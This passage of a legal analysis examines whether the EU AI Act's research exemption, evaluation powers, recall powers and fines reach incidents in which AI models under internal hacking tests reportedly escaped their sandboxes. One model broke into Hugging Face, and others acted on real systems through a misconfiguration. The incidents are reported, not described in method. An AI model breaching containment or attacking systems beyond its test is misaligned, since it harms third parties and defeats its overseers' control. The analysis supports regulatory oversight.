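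Product liability law offers a partial comparison. Gori told Soares that, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. The Court of Justice considered a related question under the previous directive in *Veedfald* (2001), where a Danish hospital had flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid from the pharmacy of another hospital run by the same county authority. The Court held that the fluid had entered circulation through its use in treatment, although nobody had sold it. But it also said the directive did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete.

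The concepts in that case differ from those in the AI Act, so the comparison is only suggestive. It supports Scannell on accidental escapes, and it also suggests that a company may not be able to avoid product rules just by keeping a product in-house.

### When is an unreleased version a new model?

The Commission has a stronger argument if the version under test was not really a new model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, define a model's lifecycle broadly. According to the summary in BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development, "whether before or after the model is marketed".

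AI companies can make several versions from one pre-training run. Suppose a company completes a run in January and starts selling version A in the EU in March. In June it tests version B, made by training the same base further in computer security. Under the guidelines, A and B are the same model. The June test therefore takes place after the model has reached the market, and Article 2(8) does not exempt the test. If B came from a new pre-training run that started in April, it would be a new model and the exemption could still apply.

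Küsters calls the model that broke into Hugging Face unreleased, but it may share a pre-training run with a product that OpenAI was already selling in Europe. Whether it does could decide the OpenAI case, and the AI Office would need OpenAI's training records to find out.

The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts. A judge might hesitate to treat a far more capable version as the same model just because it started from the same base. But the companies also benefit from grouping versions this way, since they do not have to prepare separate paperwork for every update.

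### Models that only the company uses

A company may use a model for its own work long before it sells it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and argues that the Act can cover such use:

1. A company builds its model into an AI system, such as a coding agent for its engineers.
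2. If it makes the system available for its own use in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under recital 97 of the Act, a provider that integrates its own model into a system and puts that system into service also counts as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models then apply, although no customer has access to the model.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. This follows from another sentence in the recital, which says that such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The exception would therefore not cover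 a frontier model.

Pistillo's argument has two weak points. It relies on a recital to get from the system to the model, and recitals cannot extend the articles. It also requires that the system be used "in the Union", a phrase Pistillo concedes is unclear. Use of the agent by engineers in Dublin would probably qualify, but use in San Francisco probably would not.

Pistillo also considers a broader theory, under which a company places a model on the market whenever it makes the model available in the EU for its own business. The Commission's guidelines give this theory some support, because their examples of placing on the market include a model used for "internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the theory fits the natural meaning of the words, and the theory would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

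Even on Pistillo's view, Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a company first deploys a model, internally or externally. A hacking test on a model that nobody yet uses for ordinary work would therefore be exempt. Pistillo adds that it is unclear which activities before that point the exemption covers, and whether they include pre-training. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask who was already using the tested models, where, and for what.

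*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that some of the EU's scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. This suggests that they consider the current protection insufficient, but it does not prove that the present law excludes such models.

### Two exceptions that probably do not help

The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. At first sight this helps the Commission, because a test that reaches another company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so they were acting on real systems in what was supposed to be a simulation.

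The Act uses the phrase more narrowly. Article 3(57) defines it as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes tests with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the special rules for such tests concern high-risk AI systems. An accidental connection to the internet serves none of these purposes, so the Commission would have difficulty relying on this sentence. A company that deliberately ran an agent on real networks would come closer to meeting the definition.

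Article 2(8) also requires exempt testing to comply with other EU law, so an AI company cannot use the exemption as a defence under the GDPR or national laws against hacking. But other authorities enforce those laws, and breaching them does not give the AI Office powers over the test.

The companies would also struggle to rely on the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their main models to sell them. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the model or system reaches the market or enters service.

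Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it could qualify under Article 2(6). Pistillo admits that size is a poor guide for AI, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. For the summer's incidents, purpose matters more than size, and measuring the hacking ability of a commercial model or its planned successor is not purely scientific.

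### What "development" means in Article 55

The Commission's best textual argument rests on the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks from developing a model as well as from placing it on the market or using it. If the Act did not apply to development, the word would seem pointless.

Other duties also begin early. The European Commission's *General FAQ* places the duty to notify in the development period, and a provider must document how it trained and tested its model. The Commission acknowledged the conflict with Article 2(8) in its questions and answers. Some of the duties relate explicitly or implicitly to the development stage, according to a summary of that document by the legal database Lexis+.

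Critics have good replies:

- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model may therefore not be a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense at all.
- Recital 97 provides that the duties "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".
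- Companies continue to develop models after launch, so the word "development" in Article 55 has a use even if it does not cover unreleased models.

The guidelines' passages on the model lifecycle do not settle whether the Act covers models still being tested. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the duties run from the start of pre-training "once a model qualifies" as a general-purpose model. But if Article 3(63) means that a model in development does not qualify, the duties do not apply until launch.

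#### Duties that look back from the launch

On one reading that gives effect to both articles, the Act would not be enforceable against a model during development, but a company launching the model would have to show that it had dealt properly with the risks of development. The exemptions in recitals 25 and 97 both still require a company to comply if its research leads to a product on the market. Under the Act, providers are also expected to evaluate their models before launch, and the Commission can hardly check that they did so without looking at what happened during that period.

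On this reading, a company that ignored an escape in June could not dismiss it as exempt after launching the model in September. The Commission could ask what the company had learned from the escape and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This is probably the best interpretation, since it fits the wording of Article 2(8) without making the word "development" nearly useless. It is also close to the official's promise not to enforce during testing.

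If the Act's duties applied only to models on the market, a company could avoid them by never selling a model, even if the model was more dangerous than anything on the market and the company used it to build the next one. Pistillo's theory of internal use would close part of this gap, but only for systems in service in the EU.

A court would also have to consider how clear the law was, because EU law does not allow a fine unless a company could reasonably foresee that its conduct was unlawful. OpenAI could point to the plain words of Article 2(8). The Commission could answer that it had published its questions and answers in 2024 and its guidelines in 2025, well before the incidents. Both companies had also signed the Code of Practice. As Pistillo notes, one of the Code's recitals calls for appropriate measures along the entire lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the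 market. The companies can hardly say that the Commission's view surprised them, although they could still argue that it is wrong.

### Are effects in the EU enough?

The anonymous official's argument depends on an "impact on the EU market". EU competition law has a comparable rule. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may act against conduct outside the EU if its effects inside the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A hacking agent that breaks into a European company's servers could have such effects.

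But *Intel* concerns territorial jurisdiction. It helps explain why the Commission could act against a test in California, but not why the test should lose an exemption that would also apply if it were run in the EU. Article 2(8), which has no equivalent in competition law, ends the exemption when a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, and does not mention harm.

The official could reply that an attack on Hugging Face is not testing, so the exemption does not cover it. The comparison with an escaped virus is attractive for this reason, since permission to work in a laboratory does not extend to starting an outbreak. Yet even if the attack falls outside Article 2(8), the Commission must still show that the model falls within Article 2(1)(a). That provision applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and carrying out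 an attack does not place a model on the market.

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". An agent's commands on a European server might count as output, but the provision covers systems, not models. Recital 22 also limits it to output intended for use in the EU, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to act on anyone's servers.

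Effects in the EU therefore help more to prove a breach than to show that the Act applies. Systemic risk is defined as involving a significant impact on the EU market, so harm to European customers makes it easier to show that a company overlooked such a risk. But the Commission must first show that the company had a duty to assess it.

### Four possible cases

The result depends on whether the model was already on sale in the EU, whether it escaped, and whom it affected.

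#### A model already on sale is tested internally

The Commission's case is strongest when the model being tested is already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing "prior to" a model's release, so it cannot exempt tests of a model that customers can already use. The company must assess the risks of further development and use, including its own use. The victims' location matters less, because Article 55(1)(b) covers possible risks to the EU, and an attack on a server in Texas may reveal a risk to servers in Germany.

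The Act appears to cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, if the European DIGITAL SME Alliance is right that the model was already available in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, switching off its safety restrictions for the test did not make it a new model.

OpenAI could still contest the facts. Sol needs to have been on sale in the EU during the relevant tests, and the company might say the unreleased model did the damage. The logs should show which model did what. Even if another model carried out the break-in, Sol could have contributed through the agents' shared message board.

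#### An unreleased model stays contained

In this case, the Commission and its critics reach almost the same result. Article 2(8) applies, and the official said the Commission will not enforce the Act. The company may still have to notify the Commission of the model. The AI Office can examine the earlier tests in the company's documentation if the company later launches the model, but otherwise it may never learn of them.

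#### An unreleased model escapes and affects an EU organisation

The dispute is about this case, and OpenAI's unreleased model seems to fit it. Hugging Face operates globally, and Euronews reported that the incident also affected customers in the EU. That would satisfy the official's test, but the Commission has not said how large an impact must be, so it is unclear whether one compromised European customer account would be enough.

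On the text alone, the critics have the better argument about the escape itself. The Commission would be on firmer ground if it could show any of these facts:

- The unreleased model came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU.
- The company had already put a system containing the model into service in the EU, for example for its own staff.
- The company later launched the model in the EU without dealing properly with what the escape had revealed.

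Each would require evidence from inside the company. None depends on treating a break-in as a kind of product launch.

#### An unreleased model escapes and affects only organisations outside the EU

The official's argument depends on an impact on the EU market, so it fails without one. The lifecycle argument would still hold in theory, because an attack elsewhere can reveal a risk to the EU. In practice, the Commission would be asking a court to apply a product law to a model that had never been on the EU market and had harmed nobody in the EU. It would be sensible for the Commission to wait to see whether the company launched the model.

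Whether the Act covers Anthropic's incidents is less clear than for OpenAI's, because the Commission has not said whether the models involved, including Claude Mythos 5, were available in the EU. If they were on sale there at the time, Anthropic is in the same position as OpenAI with Sol. If not, the location of the affected organisations matters, which may be why the Commission asked both companies whether the incidents had affected the EU.

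### May the Commission ask before it knows whether the Act applies?

Most of these distinctions depend on facts that only the companies have. Article 91 does not require the Commission to prove that the Act applies before requesting information. If it did, a company could block an investigation by withholding the proof. The request must go to a provider, and the Commission must need the information to assess that provider's compliance.

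OpenAI and Anthropic are providers under the Act because of the models they already sell in the EU. Information about an exempt test of an unreleased model can still be relevant to those models. The same team may have built the sandboxes for both, or the unreleased model may have exploited a weakness that a released one could also exploit. The Commission can therefore ask about the test to assess the released models, even if it cannot penalise the companies for the test.

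The General Court accepted similar reasoning in *Slovak Telekom v Commission* (2012). The Commission had asked the company about its conduct before Slovakia joined the EU in 2004, when EU competition law did not yet apply to it. The Court allowed the questions because information about that period could help the Commission assess later conduct. The comparison is close because in both situations the Commission seeks facts the law does not cover in order to decide a question that it does.

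The request would probably still be lawful if the model were later found to be exempt. EU courts judge a measure by the law and facts at the time the Commission adopted it, and in October the Commission had reasonable grounds to think that at least one of the models was on the market. However, the Commission could not use the answers to establish a breach of Article 55 in an exempt test.

The AI Office's power to request information would be much weaker against a laboratory that had never placed a model on the EU market. Such a company might not be a provider under the Act, and it could refuse to answer on that ground. Even if its model broke into a European hospital, the AI Office might have to start by asking for voluntary help.

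## What the Commission can do if the answers are unsatisfactory

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered the October letters. If the Commission is dissatisfied with the replies, its options range from sending another letter to requesting that a company take a model off the EU market. The conditions for using these options are set out in the Act and in the procedural rules for evaluations and proceedings that the Commission adopted in July 2026.

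| Step | Legal condition |
|---|---|
| Another request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | None |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Information requests have proved insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks; it must consult the AI Board |
| Compliance measures (Article 93(1)(a)) | Necessary and appropriate for compliance with Articles 53 and 54 |
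| Risk mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Necessary and appropriate |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The company offers them during a structured dialogue |
| Interim measures (2026 rules) | Urgency and an apparent infringement |
| Proceedings that may end in a fine (2026 rules) | Conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine |

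Few of these steps depend on an earlier one, so the Commission does not have to work through them in order.

### Further questions and talks

The Act sets no limit on the number of requests under Article 91, so the Commission can write again. A second request could be much narrower. For example, if OpenAI mentioned the June alert in its reply without saying who received it, the Commission could ask for the names and the messages. A court would expect the Commission to explain its purpose more precisely than it did in October, because it now knows more.

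The AI Office can also propose a structured dialogue. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, talks held before the Office requests access to a model are meant to cover the company's internal testing, safeguards against systemic risks and other measures to reduce those risks. The October questions covered much the same subjects. Talks are useful for technical matters, such as what a company counts as a breach of containment, but letters are better for facts that the Commission may later have to prove, because each letter must warn the company about fines for misleading answers.

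### Testing the models directly

Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct a model evaluation, its own technical examination of a model, for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel.

A compliance evaluation requires that information supplied under Article 91 be insufficient. The replies to the October letters fall under that article, but the companies supplied their earlier documents voluntarily, so the AI Office's finding that those documents were insufficient, which Constantin relays from Euronews, does not meet the condition. The replies could be insufficient even if complete and honest, since a company can describe its new sandbox in detail and the AI Office may still be unable to tell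 whether the model would escape it.

The AI Office can investigate systemic risks without first asking the company for information. It also does not have to wait for an alert from the scientific panel, because Article 92(1)(b) allows these investigations "in particular" after such an alert, not only after one. But the model must be one with systemic risk.

An evaluation would answer some of the October questions better than others. The AI Office could measure how often a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches bad behaviour, which is close to what it wants to know about models that are harder to monitor. But testing a model would not reveal who at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May and June.

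The AI Office may also be unable to examine the model that broke out. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models. The definition of these models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, contains a research exclusion that a company could use to refuse access to an unreleased model. The AI Office could instead test a released model from the same pre-training run, if there is one, because the Commission's guidelines treat the two as the same model.

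#### Consulting the AI Board

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board can object but cannot veto the evaluation. Skipping the consultation could still lead a court to annul the decision to evaluate. In *Germany v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision on construction products because the German version of the draft had reached a committee of national representatives too late. The comparison is loose, since that committee had a formal vote.

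The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board discussed AI incidents on 18 November, but mentions no consultation about an evaluation. The next meeting is due in early March. Article 92 does not specify a form for the consultation, so the AI Office could presumably consult the members in writing before then.

#### Access to the model

The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers. API access is enough to test how a model behaves, but it reveals little about how the model works inside.

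The 2026 rules are more specific. They list access to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and the system's internal state during use, which testers may also modify. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. The law firm CMS called the access in the March 2026 draft "extensive", while the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for its "much-needed legal certainty".

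The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Testing whether an agent tries to leave a sandbox might require a version of the model with few safeguards, but probably not a copy of the weights. The Commission must set out the technical means, the conditions and the deadline in a formal decision. The company can challenge that decision in the General Court within two months, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

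The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the company can't see the test tasks and prepare its model for them. This is a practical problem with a model that has escaped before, because companies also use logs to notice escapes. The AI Office would need good monitoring of its own before it ran a hacking test.

#### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select experts through an open call, or hire them through public procurement.

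The experts must be independent of any AI provider. When the Commission checks this, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the company concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could narrow the choice considerably, because organisations that know how to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them. However, the rules do not say that such contracts automatically disqualify an expert. OpenAI or Anthropic could object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

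### An alert from the scientific panel

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

After an alert, and once the AI Office has informed the Board, the Commission may use any of its powers over model providers to assess the matter. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" act, so it could also do nothing.

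The Commission has the same powers without an alert. An alert would add a reasoned opinion from independent experts, which the AI Office could show to the Board when proposing an evaluation, and later to a court.

To issue an alert over the summer's incidents, the panel would have to identify a concrete risk to the EU, a stricter standard than the "possible" risks that companies must assess under Article 55. Evidence that a model on sale in Europe has the same weakness that allowed an escape might be enough. The European Commission mentions no alert in its November account of the panel's work, although loss of control was among the first subjects the panel planned to work on.

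### Compliance measures, mitigation and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to change something. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
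- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

"Request" is a mild word for this power, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Compliance measures concern the duties of all model providers, such as keeping technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. The Commission might, for example, ask a company to complete its records. Mitigation measures address the danger itself and could include tighter limits on an agent's network access or a second barrier around hacking tests.

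The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the terms probably have similar meanings for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes the product back from existing customers or disables it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control or rent, so they could carry out a recall by switching off access in the EU. A restriction could be milder, perhaps letting a company keep offering a model as a chatbot but not as an agent that runs code.

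The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request mitigation, but Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is the more severe measure. The principle of proportionality reduces this difference in practice, because a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough, and the Commission would struggle to answer without having tested the model. Except in urgent cases, the Commission would probably also have to give the company at least ten working days to comment.

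A recall also makes sense only for a model that customers already have. If the model that broke into Hugging Face was never on sale in the EU, the Commission would have to direct its request at a released model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It would then need to show that the incident revealed a risk in that model.

### The missing reference to Article 55

The compliance power in Article 93(1)(a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to the incidents. The power to request documents does mention it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows. Article 55 does not make up for this omission, because its duties apply "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54 and are therefore separate from them (*EU AI Act: Article 55*).

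The omission could be a drafting error, like the wrong cross-reference in Article 91(3), or it could be deliberate. The Commission can see from a file that a document is missing, but it needs technical evidence to tell a company how to contain a model, so the drafters may have wanted the Commission to test the model first.

The EU's legislators could have added Article 55 to the compliance power in 2026, but did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the digital omnibus, amends no articles between Article 77 and Article 95, so it leaves that power unchanged. This is weak evidence of what the legislators intended, because the omnibus mainly concerned AI systems, but it gives a company one more argument against reading Article 55 into the power.

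The Commission would therefore need another way to make a company meet its Article 55 duties:

- It could evaluate the model and then request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b). This suits the duties to reduce risks and secure the model. It suits the reporting duty less well, because a late report about an old incident does not mitigate much.
- It could request a restriction under Article 93(1)(c) until the company had fixed the problem. The Act requires no evaluation for this, but a company could object that the Commission was using a sales restriction to obtain something it has no power to request directly.
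- It could accept binding commitments, if the company offered them.
- It could use the documentation duty in Article 53. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe the provider's evaluations and any adversarial testing. The Commission could demand a proper description of the tests, but not better tests.
- It could fine the company for breaching Article 55. A fine would give the company a strong reason to change its practices, without specifying how.

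An evaluation followed by a mitigation request is the safest of these options, because the Act expressly provides for it. It is also slow, since the AI Office has to consult the Board, obtain access and run the tests before the Commission can request mitigation. The Commission can therefore enforce Article 55, but it has no quick and clearly lawful way to order a company to comply with it.

#### Stronger powers over AI systems

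The omnibus lets the AI Office issue the kind of order that is unavailable here, but only for some AI systems. Under the new Article 75c, the office can order a company to take "the necessary measures to ensure compliance". Under Article 75a, it can inspect the company's premises in the EU and ask staff for explanations on the spot. Broadly, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT.

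The Act's rules for high-risk systems are unlikely to help much with the summer's incidents, because an agent in an internal hacking test is very unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Article 55 imposes its duties on providers of models. Articles 91 to 93 give no power to inspect a model provider's premises, so the AI Office depends heavily on what the companies send it.

Unlike Article 91, Article 75a also distinguishes simple requests from requests by decision. The AI Office may have taken the title of its August letters from the new article, although those letters concerned model providers' duties.

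### Binding commitments

The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid much of this by offering mitigation measures during a structured dialogue under Article 93. The Commission may then make those measures binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Article 93(3) lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding without first finding an infringement. This could appeal to both sides, because they would not have to settle whether the research exemption covers the incidents. OpenAI could base its commitments on the plan of action it published in August. It might promise, for example, to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet, and to let an outside auditor check them.

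The disadvantage is that the legal dispute would still be unresolved when the next incident happened. The public also might not learn what the company had promised. The omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its commitment decisions on AI systems, but Article 93 has no such requirement for models.

The 2026 rules allow the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. An omission from the October replies could therefore lead it to reopen proceedings long after a settlement.

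### What formal proceedings would add

Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that the company had broken the law. The 2026 rules set no minimum level of suspicion for opening a case and no deadline for finishing it.

The Commission would gain no new powers of investigation, because it can already send requests, evaluate models and request measures before it opens proceedings. The main changes would be procedural:

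- The Commission would have to close the case by a formal decision if it found no grounds for a fine. It can let an inquiry that consists only of letters lapse without saying so.
- The company could ask to see the evidence, but only after the Commission had sent its preliminary findings.
- If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on somebody else's model, the Commission would have to hear that company before closing it. Being the victim of a hack does not by itself give Hugging Face this right.

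#### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the 2026 rules allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the law. The infringement can be of any part of the Act, so the power would cover breaches of Article 55.

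The legal basis for interim measures against model providers is uncertain because the Act itself does not mention them. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European job-search network, the Court of Justice confirmed that implementing rules may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. The Court upheld the Commission's rules in that case, but a company could argue that a power to block a model does more than add detail to the Act.

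The Commission could rely on *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. But the Court derived that power from the Commission's express power to order companies to end an infringement. The Commission has no such express power for Article 55, so the precedent is less helpful.

The rules allow interim measures "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the Commission could not order them after opening a case. It would also find it hard to show urgency in December over incidents from the spring and summer, unless the companies' replies revealed newer escapes.

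### The two cases in December 2026

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company by 6 December, when Stanciuc summarised a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies, which is consistent with that report because officials can prepare a case while reading the answers. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg.

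The AI Office briefed the scientific panel on its "first enforcement actions" on 23 November. These were probably the information requests, because the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had sent nothing else.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission will go from questions to proceedings without evaluating a model. That would be lawful. It would also make sense if the case is mainly about what the companies knew and how they responded, because the Commission would prove that from documents. It could still evaluate a model later if it doubted that the new safeguards worked.

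### How far the Commission should go

According to Uuk's summary, the open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain calls for the Commission to use "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the AI researcher Stuart Russell support the letter. It is addressed to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state or government meet. The European Council does not decide individual cases, but its members can give the Commission political support.

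An evaluation would partly address the letter's complaint about relying on companies' own declarations, because the AI Office could check some of their claims directly.

One argument for restraint is that the research exemption may put the tests outside the Act. If the Commission took a drastic measure and then lost in court on that ground, it would be in a weaker position against every other provider. Withdrawing a model would also disrupt European businesses that use it and had nothing to do with the incidents.

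Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, so harsh treatment could also discourage voluntary disclosure. This argument is stronger for near misses, which the AI Office may never hear about unless a company volunteers them, than for serious incidents, which companies must report anyway.

An evaluation is much easier to justify on the public evidence than a withdrawal. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models now on sale in Europe share the weaknesses behind the escapes. If the AI Office tested one and found that it could still break out of an improved sandbox, the Commission would have good grounds to request new safeguards, and to restrict the model if the company refused.

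## Fines for breaches and for bad answers

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for what they have already done, including how they answered its information requests. The digital omnibus left this article unchanged.

### The four grounds

In the text that the European Commission publishes, a provider risks a fine if it "intentionally or negligently":

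- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission says it has only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, so they cannot yet have ignored a measure or refused access. For now they risk fines for breaching the Act and for bad answers. The "relevant provisions" almost certainly include Article 55. The Commission's power to request compliance measures refers only to Articles 53 and 54, but its power to fine has no such restriction.

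A bad answer is itself an infringement, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model was unsafe, that anyone suffered harm or that the company broke Article 55. Suppose a company replied that its models had breached containment four times, but its logs recorded five breaches. The answer would be incomplete even if the company had handled all five properly and the research exemption covered every test.

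An answer is incorrect if it gives a wrong date, and incomplete if it leaves out a breach. It is misleading if each statement is true but together they give a false impression. For example, a company might write that its model took no customer data when it knows that the model took employees' data.

Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Some refusals are probably lawful, such as withholding privileged legal advice or declining to admit an infringement. A company that openly declines such a question and explains why is safer than one that answers only part of it and conceals what it left out.

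The Act is less clear on whether a company can be fined for incorrect information it volunteers. Article 101 refers to Article 91 where it covers ignored requests, but not where it covers incorrect information. Read literally, it could therefore allow a fine for a misleading incident report. A court would probably read the provision more narrowly, because the Act requires a warning about fines only in a formal request.

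### Intent or negligence

No court has interpreted these words in Article 101, but courts have interpreted the same requirement in other fields. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case about a German property company, the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. The company need not have realised that it was breaking the law, and the authority need not show that management knew about the conduct.

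If the same test applies here, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by saying that the staff who saw models reaching the internet in May never told its executives. The test would also apply to the replies. A company would probably be negligent if it left out a breach because nobody asked the testing team, but probably not if it searched its records thoroughly and missed a breach that was very hard to detect.

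In *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that a company can be fined for breaching competition law even if its lawyer wrongly told it that its conduct was lawful. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not be safe from a fine just because their lawyers considered the tests exempt. A better defence would be that the Act itself was too unclear for anyone to foresee a fine.

### Earlier fines for bad information

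The best-known precedent is the €110 million fine that the Commission imposed on Facebook in May 2017. When Facebook sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It said this in its notification of the deal and again in reply to a request for information. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this.

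The Commission fined Facebook €55 million for each of two false statements. It left its approval of the merger in place because it had not relied on those statements alone.

The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 in a similar case. While seeking approval to buy a maker of wind turbine blades, the company had said it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from somebody else that General Electric was already offering such a turbine to customers. The company corrected its filing within weeks and the Commission approved the deal, but still imposed the fine.

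These cases support the view that the Commission can fine a company for a bad answer even if the answer had no effect. The General Electric case, which involved a product not yet on sale, also suggests that an AI company would take a similar risk if it were asked about all its models and mentioned only the released ones.

The comparison has limits. Both companies had asked the Commission to approve a deal, and merger reviews have short deadlines, so officials had to rely heavily on what the companies told them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not asked the Commission to approve anything, although the AI Office also depends heavily on companies' answers. In addition, no court tested the Commission's reasoning in the Facebook case, because Facebook accepted that it had broken the rules.

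The merger rules cap a fine for misleading information at 1% of turnover, while the AI Act allows up to 3%. Each of Facebook's fines was about 0.2% of its 2016 revenue of $27.6 billion. The same share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be a little under $30 million.

### The maximum fine

The ceiling depends on the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, which is *T* in this formula:

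maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

The two amounts are equal when turnover *T* is €15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million. Both companies have a higher turnover than that, so the percentage sets their maximum fine. Sales outside the EU count in full toward *T*.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Ceiling (3%) | Ceiling in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $392 million | about €347 million |
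| Anthropic | nearly $4.6 billion | about $138 million | about €122 million |

The euro amounts use a rate of $1.13 per euro, roughly the average for 2025. OpenAI's revenue figure is from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI has not published its accounts, and the numbers come from audited documents that the journalist Ed Zitron saw and the Financial Times verified, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's figure comes from its draft stock market prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

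These ceilings will probably be out of date before the Commission can use them. In competition law, the "preceding" year normally means the last full financial year before the decision to impose a fine, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Britannia Alloys* (2007). The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December and must give a company at least three weeks to respond to its findings. A decision before 2027 is therefore almost impossible, and one in 2027 would normally be based on 2026 turnover.
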